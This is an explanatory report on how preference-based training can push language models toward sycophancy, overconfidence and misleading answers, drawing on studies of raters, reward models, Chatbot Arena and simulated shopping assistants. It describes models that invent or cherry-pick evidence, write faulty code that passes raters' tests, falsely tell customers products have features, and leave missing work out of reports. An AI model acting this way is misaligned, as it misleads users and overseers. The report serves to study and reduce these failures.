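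Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the manipulation by mixing in safety training or having another model filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, and sometimes the manipulation became subtler. Baidu had better results when it penalized exaggeration during training. However, it was measuring the same qualities it had rewarded, and subtler misleading claims might not have lowered its scores.

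### Advertising in chatbots

Chatbots have also begun to carry ads. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* mentions ads in Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus. OpenAI announced on January 16, 2026, that it would soon test ads in the free version of ChatGPT. The essay warns that a chatbot might recommend an airline because the airline pays for each mention, but it gives no evidence that any company has trained a model to do this.

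A company could use clicks on these advertisements to decide which ones to show, as websites have done for years. It could also use them to train a model that writes advertisements, as Meta did. Using clicks or purchases to train the chatbot's own answers would be more serious, because people may take those answers as impartial advice. It isn't publicly known whether any company does this.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell from a chatbot's answers alone which rewards were used to train it. It might recommend a hotel because its training rewarded recommendations that led to bookings, because the hotel's publicity was in the text it learned from, or because the hotel is good. The company's record of the rewards it used would be much better evidence.

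Advertising could influence a chatbot's answers even if the company never trained it on advertising clicks, because a company paid to show advertisements earns more when people use the chatbot more. OpenAI already looks at patterns of use when it tests new versions of its models, so a version that kept people talking longer could have an advantage, whatever their reason for staying.

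## Do raters reward convincing answers over correct ones?

The thumbs-up clicks behind the GPT-4o update came from people judging answers to their own questions. Paid raters ought to be harder to flatter, since judging answers is their job and they often have no stake in the question. They may still be swayed by a confident tone, because they can notice it at once, while checking a single fact may take several minutes.

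### Errors in confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, by whatever standard they liked. Language models had written most of these texts. A second group marked specific kinds of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered a text's score the most. Factual errors and details that contradicted the source lowered it much less.

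To test whether raters were missing the factual errors, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. They checked a sample of the answers themselves and compared their results with the crowdworkers'.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
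| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' error counts reversed the researchers' order. The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Even if every error they marked was real, they caught only about one in eleven of the errors in the assertive answers, compared with more than half in the cautious ones. They had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers.

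The researchers' percentages correspond to 14 faulty answers out of 57 in the assertive group and 6 out of 48 in the cautious one. Chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in eight, so the assertive answers may not really have been less accurate. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. But the gap between the researchers and the crowdworkers on the assertive answers is far too large to be due to chance.

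Assertive answers also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. That could mean raters reward assertiveness, or that good answers tend to be assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers scored equally well. Hosking and colleagues called this preliminary evidence about RLHF, since the models also differed in other ways.

### Agreement with the user

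*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that early chatbots backed down easily when users questioned their answers. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset published by Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose between two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the features that helped an answer most, but truthfulness also helped.

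Training can magnify a preference of that size. Suppose raters choose the agreeable answer 56 percent of the time, the reward model learns that rate exactly, and the starting model gives the agreeable answer half the time. With the weakest penalty from the earlier fine-tuning example, a β of 0.1, training would raise the agreeable answer's share to about 92 percent.

In practice, optimizing against a reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more inclined to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used its reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers were less likely than the average answer to repeat users' mistakes. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

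A further experiment compared truthful answers with flattering ones. For each of 266 common misconceptions, the researchers prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The persuasive answer was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Claude 2's reward model scored it above the bare correction for 95 percent of the misconceptions. The model usually scored the explained correction above the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive answer higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

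Agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer went along with it. They examined three large sets of human choices: HH-RLHF; votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question and pick the better of two anonymous models' answers; and Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

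| Source of the choices | Preferred answer agreed more with the user | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the two answers differed in agreeableness, people in the first two groups chose the more agreeable one 59 percent of the time. In Community Alignment the figure was 52 percent, barely above chance.

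Much of this preference was reasonable. When users made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost in all three sets. The sets differed when users made an invalid claim about morals or personal relationships. The more agreeable answer then won by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but lost by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

Arena's voters may be more partial because they are judging answers to their own questions, as ordinary users do. But the three sets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so this is only a guess. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that, in particular circumstances, human choices can train models to flatter, which is a narrower claim than that raters generally like flattery.

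### Length and tone in public rankings

Chatbot Arena uses its votes to rank models, so developers have a reason to please its voters. In August 2024 its researchers tried to separate what voters thought of an answer's content from what they thought of its style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, started from the Bradley–Terry model, which explains votes by the models' strengths alone, and added terms for style:

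log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …

Here s is a model's strength, each d is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the effect of that difference on voters. The difference in length is a share of the two answers' combined length, so an extra 20 tokens (units of text, usually a little shorter than a word) counts for 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 500 and 520.

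Length had by far the largest effect. After the formula adjusted for style, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the adjustment. The coefficient for length was about eight times as large as the one for headings or for a very positive tone, and emoji made almost no difference. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival public ranking that also adjusts for length and formatting, as well as for how long an answer takes to load.

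These adjustments can't show that voters were wrong to prefer long answers. A longer answer may contain more of what the voter wanted, and the formula would then treat part of its quality as style. Adjusting for tone has the same problem. LMArena's example of a negative tone is an answer to a riddle about Sally, who has three brothers, each of whom has two sisters. The answer is slightly rude, but it is also wrong, since it says Sally has seven sisters when she has one. A voter could dislike it for either reason.

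Newer work suggests that accuracy counts for more than style. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analyzed about 128,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, using an AI judge to score each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10. Voters valued accuracy most, but they differed widely in how much weight they gave it, and style mattered as well. Fradkin, Si and Zervas estimated that choosing answers to suit each user's tastes would beat the best single model 65 percent of the time, even though the chosen answers came from models with lower average benchmark scores.

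This is the best evidence against the idea that people vote mainly for polish, but the study was unlikely to detect convincing errors. Its formula assumes that, other things equal, a less accurate answer is never better, so it could measure how much voters valued accuracy but not whether they preferred mistakes. The AI judge was also given only the question and the answer, so if an error fooled both the judge and the voter, the study would have counted it as an accurate answer that won.

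### What reward models pick up

Developers replace raters with a reward model during training, so the reward model's biases affect the finished model more directly than the raters' do. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models, four of them recent, on questions with known answers.

The oldest model favored long-winded answers. Developers chose training data for the newer models to remove that preference, but several of those models made the opposite mistake, choosing a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one.

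The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and left others plain. All five reward models scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6 percent. Training a chatbot with such a reward model would encourage it to sound certain whether or not it was right.

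To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues picked questions that each reward model got right, then added a user suggesting a wrong answer. The reward models then favored the wrong answer 24 to 63 percent of the time. The one that led a standard benchmark for reward models did so 31 percent of the time.

Researchers could reduce a reward model's length and hedging biases by finding the pattern in its internal activity that went with each bias and subtracting it. This didn't work for the bias toward agreeing with users, because the same pattern also helped the reward model side with users who were right. One model from the Allen Institute for AI backed the user's answer 99.6 percent of the time when it was correct and 58 percent of the time when it was wrong.

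Fein and colleagues didn't train chatbots with these reward models, so the study doesn't show how much of each bias would carry over to a chatbot. It also doesn't trace the biases to raters. Some could come from the language models underlying the reward models, or from AI-labeled preference data.

### Training a model to convince hurried readers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval makes a model better at persuading people than at being right. One small model answered questions about long texts, averaging about 5,000 tokens, by choosing between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one and arguing for its choice. Another small model wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

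The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using either a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments or one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, since their raters usually tested a program on two or three simple cases.

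Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the reading answers. They had the text but only three minutes for each question. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew which answers came from a trained model.

| Setting | Rise in answers raters approved | Wrong answers raters accepted, before and after | Raters' overall error rate, before and after |
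|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. In the first setting, raters were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

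Part of the change was in how the reading model used evidence. One question was about what would happen if money were redirected to open-access journals, which are free to read. The untrained model defended the wrong answer in general terms, while the trained model defended it with a long quotation full of names, dates and sums of money. Wen and colleagues describe its statistical evidence as fabricated, but a rater commented: "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." On another question, about whether a race called the Belphins were robots or aliens, the trained model quoted real fragments of the story that seemed to support the wrong choice. The quotations were selective, like the claims in the Schlitz advertisements, and a rater who looked them up would have found them in the text.

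The untrained model also invented evidence, but clumsily, sometimes quoting passages that supported the other answer. Training seems to have made the model better at inventing evidence.

Something similar happened with programs. In one case, the trained model's faulty program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent of the full set but failed the rater's first test. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, so raters had to rely on their tests instead of reading it.

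Wen and colleagues also trained versions with a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and raters' acceptance of their wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not just further training in general, made the errors harder to spot.

### The story the reward model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment, but when they repeated the training for the reading task, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), published on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, they trace this to two faults in the setup.

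The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could assess whether an argument sounded right but couldn't check it. The model being trained did receive the story, but the software cut it off after about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. A model that answered every remaining question correctly and guessed on the others would score only about 57 percent. Accuracy therefore had almost no room to improve, though training could still make the arguments more persuasive.

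The critics say the original paper mentions neither fault, which is slightly unfair because a table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them. But few readers would have realized from the table that the reward model was scoring arguments about a story it had not been given.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the reward from general preferences. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, though a training curve in their appendix shows a rise from 36 to 70 percent. This time, the reward and accuracy rose together.

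This is strong evidence that the original result depended on its setup, but it doesn't show which part was responsible. When the critics put the two faults back and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but no longer fell as the reward rose. In their summary, the critics attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their own test suggests that the newer model or the reasoning step also made a difference. They say their computing budget was too small to test the two separately, since each run occupied eight high-end chips for about three days.

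They also counted reward hacking only when the reward went up and accuracy went down. Wen and colleagues were concerned with a broader problem, approval growing faster than correctness, which can happen while accuracy stays level. Settling whether the arguments became more misleading requires human raters, and the rerun had none.

For the same reason, nobody knows whether the errors that remained in the corrected version were easier or harder to catch. Suppose they became as convincing as in the original study, so that raters accepted 70 percent of them instead of 47 percent. If accuracy stayed at 50 percent, the number of wrong answers accepted would rise from 23 to 35 in every hundred answers. If accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, that number would fall from 24 to 20. A developer that avoided the two faults could therefore produce a model that misled people less often, even though each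 of its errors was harder to catch.

The original authors stand by their conclusion. They say they withheld the story to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document, and that judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. They add that popular training software often cuts long texts short, and that many companies can't afford to train on full ones.

The last point is reasonable, since a fault that many developers share is worth studying. The defense for withholding the story from the reward model is weaker, because judges in the earlier research had other help in checking an argument, and Wen and colleagues' own raters could read the story. The reward model therefore had less information than the hurried people it was supposed to represent.

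The programming result has held up better, but this is mainly because nobody has rerun the experiment. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### Scoring without the source

The faults affect how the model came to write its misleading arguments, not how people reacted to those arguments. Thirty-five readers who had access to the text and were paid more for being right still accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. This agrees with Hosking and colleagues' finding that raters overlook errors in confident answers, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces misleading arguments.

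The missing story also shows what happens when a scorer can't see what would make an answer true. In the earlier example of ten advertising drafts, the winner averaged 1.03 units of useful information and 0.51 of exaggeration. If readers could no longer tell how informative a draft was, the winner's expected information would drop to zero, the level of a typical draft. Its expected exaggeration would rise to 0.69, because only exaggeration and noise would affect the scores. More raters or comparisons would measure readers' reactions more precisely, but they wouldn't make the winner more informative.

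A real reward model can usually distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones to some extent. Correct arguments may sound different from incorrect ones, and the model has learned many facts in training. The risk of rewarding a convincing but wrong answer is greatest when the answer depends on specific information the model doesn't have access to, such as a private document or the files an AI agent has been working on.

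Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll also worked on the experiments in which models learned to manipulate susceptible users. They object that Wen and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence of how strong that incentive is when developers train on raters' judgments rather than users' reactions.

### Sycophancy in recent models

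Sycophancy has persisted since the chatbots of 2023. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests of seven model families in which a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led the models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7 percent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6 to 95.1 percent.

Inappropriate agreement may also have causes other than raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by placing a profile of the user just before the question, as a chatbot with a memory might do. This raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different person also raised it, so the models weren't simply fitting their answers to the user.

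AI graders can encourage agreement too. In another experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a grader scored a small Llama model's answers for qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps of training, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than versions whose graders were told to play those qualities down. The researchers had picked these qualities because they were likely to have this effect, and qualities picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. The experiment shows that a grader can cause the problem without any human rater, but not that graders usually do.

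A model can also mislead by leaving something out. For example, an AI agent might be unable to finish part of a job because a file is missing, and not say so in its report.

A rater who sees only the report might well prefer it to one that mentions the missing file, because it reads like finished work. But rewards for completing tasks or for brevity could also encourage the omission, so a developer couldn't identify the cause from the omission alone. To investigate, the developer could show raters two reports on the same job, identical except that one mentions the missing file. If raters preferred the report that left it out, the developer could then train one version of the model with those ratings and another without them, and count the omissions in each.

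## How far does the advertising record carry over to preference-based fine-tuning?

In April 2025, as ChatGPT's users complained about flattery, *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* (Goedecke, 2025) compared the flattery with online sellers' tricks, such as subscriptions that are hard to cancel and prices that rise during checkout. Some readers objected that AI companies hadn't intended the flattery. Goedecke replied that it was largely deliberate, and that a dark pattern can be accidental anyway.

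Paleka, in *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, compares A/B testing of chatbots to evolution, because an update is launched only if it keeps users coming back. Paleka doubts that such tests have shaped models much so far, since each one determines only whether a single update is kept. The link to advertising is more direct in Meta's AdLlama, whose training Jiang and colleagues describe as RLHF with advertising results in place of human comparisons.

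These comparisons mostly concern people using a product. Paid raters are in a different position.

### Who finds out that an answer was wrong?

Like a reader who mails a coupon for liniment before trying it, a rater picks a chatbot's answer before anyone has acted on it. But in one way the rater is a weaker check than the buyer. A buyer who finds the liniment useless may not order again, and an advertiser who tracks repeat orders will notice. If a chatbot's answer sends someone to the wrong tax form, the rater who preferred it never finds out, and neither does the developer unless it has some way of collecting complaints.

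In other ways, raters are better placed. A developer can pay them for accuracy, give them sources and time, and include questions with known answers to see who is careful. Raters also compare two answers to the same question, so if the answers contradict each other, they know at least one is wrong. But a comparison can't expose a fault that both answers share. If both omit a drug's main side effect, the rater has to choose between them on other grounds.

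### Restraints built into training

The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how much training can change it, but it restrains good and bad changes alike. Suppose a model's answers vary in information (q) and exaggeration (e) as the ten advertising drafts did, and the reward is q + 0.5e. With a penalty β of 1, training raises average information by 1 and average exaggeration by 0.5. Doubling the penalty halves both, so the model still gains half a unit of exaggeration for every unit of information.

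Shapira and colleagues propose a more selective restraint. Their corrected model stays as close as possible to the fully trained one while agreeing with users no more than it did before training. This leaves in place any sycophancy the model already had, and the developer has to know in advance which trait to restrain.

Checkable rewards and written principles can change the balance between information and exaggeration, because they don't depend only on a reader's impression. OpenAI says it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its published principles, as well as whether users like them. Hopkins's chemists could reject false claims, but they had no way to make true ones bring in more coupons. Still, OpenAI was already using several kinds of reward when its April 2025 update went wrong.

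### Do returning users keep a chatbot honest?

Nelson argued that sellers who depend on repeat customers have reason to make good products. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) makes a similar case. The company says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. It also says that spending less time in the product is often a sign of success. OpenAI is describing its own aims here, but it does have an incentive to be useful, because subscribers can cancel.

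Return visits are a better sign of a chatbot's quality for some uses than for others. Someone whose code keeps failing will probably try another chatbot, but someone who wants reassurance may return because the chatbot always agrees. Paleka adds that a model could keep users by rarely admitting ignorance or by ending each answer with an invitation to continue. *Position* (2026), which argues for models optimized for well-being, warns that retention goals favor easy, satisfying conversations over uncomfortable ones that would do more good.

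Goedecke describes a case that would reverse Nelson's argument. A chatbot convinces someone that their work is brilliant, the world ignores it, and the disappointed person goes back to the chatbot for comfort. The bad advice would bring the person back, unlike a bad shampoo, which loses its customer. This is speculation, and testing it would require following people for months after they received the advice.

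### One message or a whole model

An advertising test changes one message. Upworthy ran 32,487 tests in about two years, and each affected the headline of a single story. Editors had to apply any general lesson to later headlines themselves, and they could forget or misread it. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on a similar number of prompts, about 33,000, but used the resulting scores to alter a model that then answered every later question. A slight preference among raters can therefore affect answers on subjects that no rater saw. For the same reason, a developer can correct a fault throughout the model, while an advertiser would have to rewrite each advertisement.

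### Predictions that could fail

The four conditions that favor exaggeration in advertising are claims that are hard to check, early measurement, harm that falls on others, and many rounds of selection. They suggest predictions about language models. Almost any training changes how a model writes, so each test should compare two versions trained the same way except for the condition being tested.

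| Condition | Expected drift | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters have no means of checking facts | Answers become more confident without becoming equally more accurate | Models trained by raters with and without sources turn out equally overconfident |
| Training penalizes false statements but not omissions | Misleading omissions increase more than false statements do | Omissions are no more common than in a model trained without the penalty |
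| A full set of tests decides the reward for code | Little increase in faulty code that looks correct | Programmers accept as many faulty programs as they do from a model trained on a few easy tests |
| Users rate answers at once instead of after acting on them | More flattery and overselling | Both kinds of rating produce models that leave users equally well off |
| Training continues after accuracy has stopped improving | Approval keeps rising because of tone, length or agreement | Approval stops rising when accuracy does |
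| Users can't trace a bad outcome to the answer | Delayed ratings help little | Delayed ratings improve this kind of advice as much as advice on goods that buyers can inspect |

The prediction about code has some indirect support, because Wen and colleagues found that raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less when the reward depended on correctness. To check the prediction directly, researchers could train one model on two easy tests per problem and another on the full set, then give programmers only the faulty programs from each. Even a full set of tests covers only what its writers thought of, so the prediction doesn't extend to code that passes every test but is insecure.

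### Rating an answer after the consequences are known

The best evidence on delayed ratings comes from a simulated shop. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. Each customer, played by a larger Llama model, needed a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chose among three products or bought nothing. The assistant had a list of each product's features, some marked as unspecified, but the customer had to ask about them.

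The researchers trained one version of the assistant on immediate ratings. After choosing a product, the simulated customer compared two conversations and picked the one with better service. For the other version, the customer learned whether the chosen product had the required feature before judging the service. The researchers call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. Each method used 10,000 comparisons for training.

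They measured the customer's benefit on a scale from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying $1,250 when the cheapest suitable television was $1,000 would score 0.8.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
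|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: benefit | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: satisfaction right after choosing (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

An average benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of the simulated customers bought something that lacked what they needed. The customers were almost perfectly satisfied, though on average they would have been better off buying nothing. The assistant had learned to tell them that unsuitable products were suitable.

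The lower rows come from an experiment with 200 people, half of whom used each version. Right after choosing, the two groups were about equally satisfied, and the small difference could easily be chance. A clear difference appeared only when people learned what they had bought, so an A/B test that counted the earlier ratings would have given the developer almost no reason to prefer the better assistant.

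The experiment had 200 participants but used only ten shopping scenarios, with answers written in advance, so it sampled a narrow range of the assistants' behavior. But the second version did consistently better across the scenarios. None of the ratings used in training came from humans, which is a larger source of uncertainty. Real customers might have grown suspicious of an assistant that recommended everything, and a model trained on their ratings might then have exaggerated less.

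The method works because a customer's immediate rating depends on what they expect from the product, and the assistant can influence that expectation. Rating in hindsight replaces the expectation with a simulated outcome, which the assistant's wording can't improve. The simulation doesn't have to be very good. When the small model that served as the assistant also simulated the outcomes, the benefit was still positive, at 0.12.

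Liang and colleagues also worked out how much hindsight is enough. Suppose a developer compares two assistants by their consequences over the next N steps and ignores everything later. The estimated difference between them can then be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest − lowest value of one step) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and each step is worth between 0 and 1, the largest possible error is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 after ten steps and 0.4 after thirty.

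That guarantee depends on people judging the consequences correctly. Someone who bought the wrong television can see the mistake as soon as they have the facts. Liquozone's customers had weeks to watch the results, but many credited it with recoveries that would have happened anyway. Delayed ratings should therefore help most with advice about things people can eventually check.

Although the researchers trained only on shopping conversations, the training affected other tasks. On a test of recognizing invented answers to questions, Llama 3's accuracy fell from 57 to 50 percent after training on immediate ratings, and was 58 percent after training with hindsight. On another set of tests for made-up content, its average went from 44 to 43 percent after training on immediate ratings, but rose to 50 percent after training with hindsight.

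Collecting real delayed ratings would be slower, but *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that a single judgment made during a conversation may be incomplete or misleading when the consequences come later. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. It also suggests learning from later purchases, returns and cancellations, partly because people who give up on a chatbot may still be polite to it. It is not yet clear whether this works over long periods. Returns would also miss buyers who never notice a fault, just as refunds missed political donors who never noticed a problem.

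### What the shopping assistant told its customers

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined more closely how such assistants misled people. They varied the information Llama 3 had about a feature the customer wanted, then counted how often it claimed that the cheapest product had that feature.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training for immediate satisfaction |
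|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The paper concludes that training increased deception more when the truth was unknown. That is correct in percentage points, since claims about unspecified features rose by 64 points and false claims about features the assistant knew to be missing rose by 56. But the first rose fourfold and the second almost sixfold, so the safer conclusion is that both rose greatly. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate how likely the model considered each claim to be true. After training, what the assistant told customers depended much less on those estimates, though it seems to have kept its knowledge of the products.

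Selective claims, which are true but misleading, also became more common after training, and the drop in the customer's benefit associated with each one grew from 0.49 to 0.89. The drop for unsupported claims hardly changed, from 0.58 to 0.53. An AI judge decided which statements were misleading. It usually agreed with the majority of human judges, but those judges agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance.

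This doesn't yet test the prediction about omissions, because nothing in the training penalized false statements. The simulated shop would suit that test well because the researchers have the true list of features. They could penalize every false claim, retrain the assistant, and see whether it starts answering questions about a missing feature by praising the screen instead.

### Helping raters to check

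Giving raters access to sources helps only if they use them. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to look facts up, but the workers caught only about one in eleven of the errors in assertive answers. Even a moderate improvement could matter. Suppose an invented statistic makes a rater 10 points more likely to choose an answer if the rater misses it, and 60 points less likely if the rater catches it. Inventing statistics then makes an answer more likely to be chosen, on average, as long as raters catch fewer than one in seven. The average effect is a gain of about 4 points if they catch one in eleven, and a loss of 25 if they catch one in two.

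An AI assistant could help raters find errors, but developers should choose one by measuring whether it improves the raters' judgments. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several styles of AI advice for people evaluating information. The style that improved accuracy most and prompted the deepest reflection was third in popularity. The most popular style, which participants called concise and easy to use, produced no significant gain in accuracy. A developer who picked the aid raters liked best would repeat the mistake of selecting for approval, this time before the rating begins.

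Asking raters how sure they are may not reveal which answers need a second look. Wen and colleagues report, as a preliminary result, that after the reading model was trained, raters marked more of its wrong arguments as correct with complete confidence. A developer that sent experts only the answers raters were unsure about would miss these errors, though checking a random sample would catch some of them.

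### Rewarding honest doubt

On questions with known answers, the usual reward is one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A model loses nothing by guessing and gains nothing by admitting doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had a model state its confidence, q, with each answer, and used the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right. Stating 60 percent confidence earns 0.36 on average, and claiming certainty earns only 0.20. A deliberately wrong answer with no confidence earns 0. The model therefore does best by finding the likeliest answer and stating its true probability.

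With the logarithmic penalty that forecasters often use, the honest answer in this example would score −0.07 on average, so the model could score higher by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero stated confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that some other formulas punish slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and some do the reverse. The developer of a medical chatbot might prefer one that punishes overconfidence more.

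Damani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which had been removed. The model was right 62.1 percent of the time with the new reward and 63.0 percent with the usual one. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 3 percentage points with the new reward and 37 with the usual one. A model that was right 63 percent of the time and always claimed to be certain would have the same 37-point gap. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 40 points before training, 46 after training with the usual reward and 21 after training with the new one.

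No rater took part in this training, yet the usual reward left the model overconfident. A chatbot's overconfidence is therefore poor evidence that raters preferred a confident tone. The method also needs questions with known answers, which most requests for advice don't have. A later stage of training could undo the benefit if it used a reward model that gives hedged answers lower scores, as did the five that Fein and colleagues tested.

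### AI agents that look for remedies

OpenAI's evaluations before the April 2025 launch did not specifically check for sycophancy, and the company has since added a check. That check becomes less independent, and so less informative, if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for remedies to ten failures, including sycophancy and the concealment of uncertainty. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about half an hour of training on one chip, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours.

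Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one it closed. If a model resisted users' false beliefs 60 percent of the time before training and 70 percent afterwards, the method had closed a quarter of the gap. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks so that a method that failed to improve on even one of them scored zero overall. When agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

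For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers used that benchmark to choose among the best methods, so for the final test they used simulated conversations from Petri, an auditing tool. In those conversations, the chosen methods did better than the original model on almost every failure.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap for deception, while two comparison runs on sycophancy closed 23 and 29 percent. Nearly all the sycophancy methods trained the model on those of its own answers that didn't give in to the user. When the researchers asked for more original ideas, the winning sycophancy method scored at least as well on the benchmarks but did worse in the Petri conversations, which served as an independent audit.

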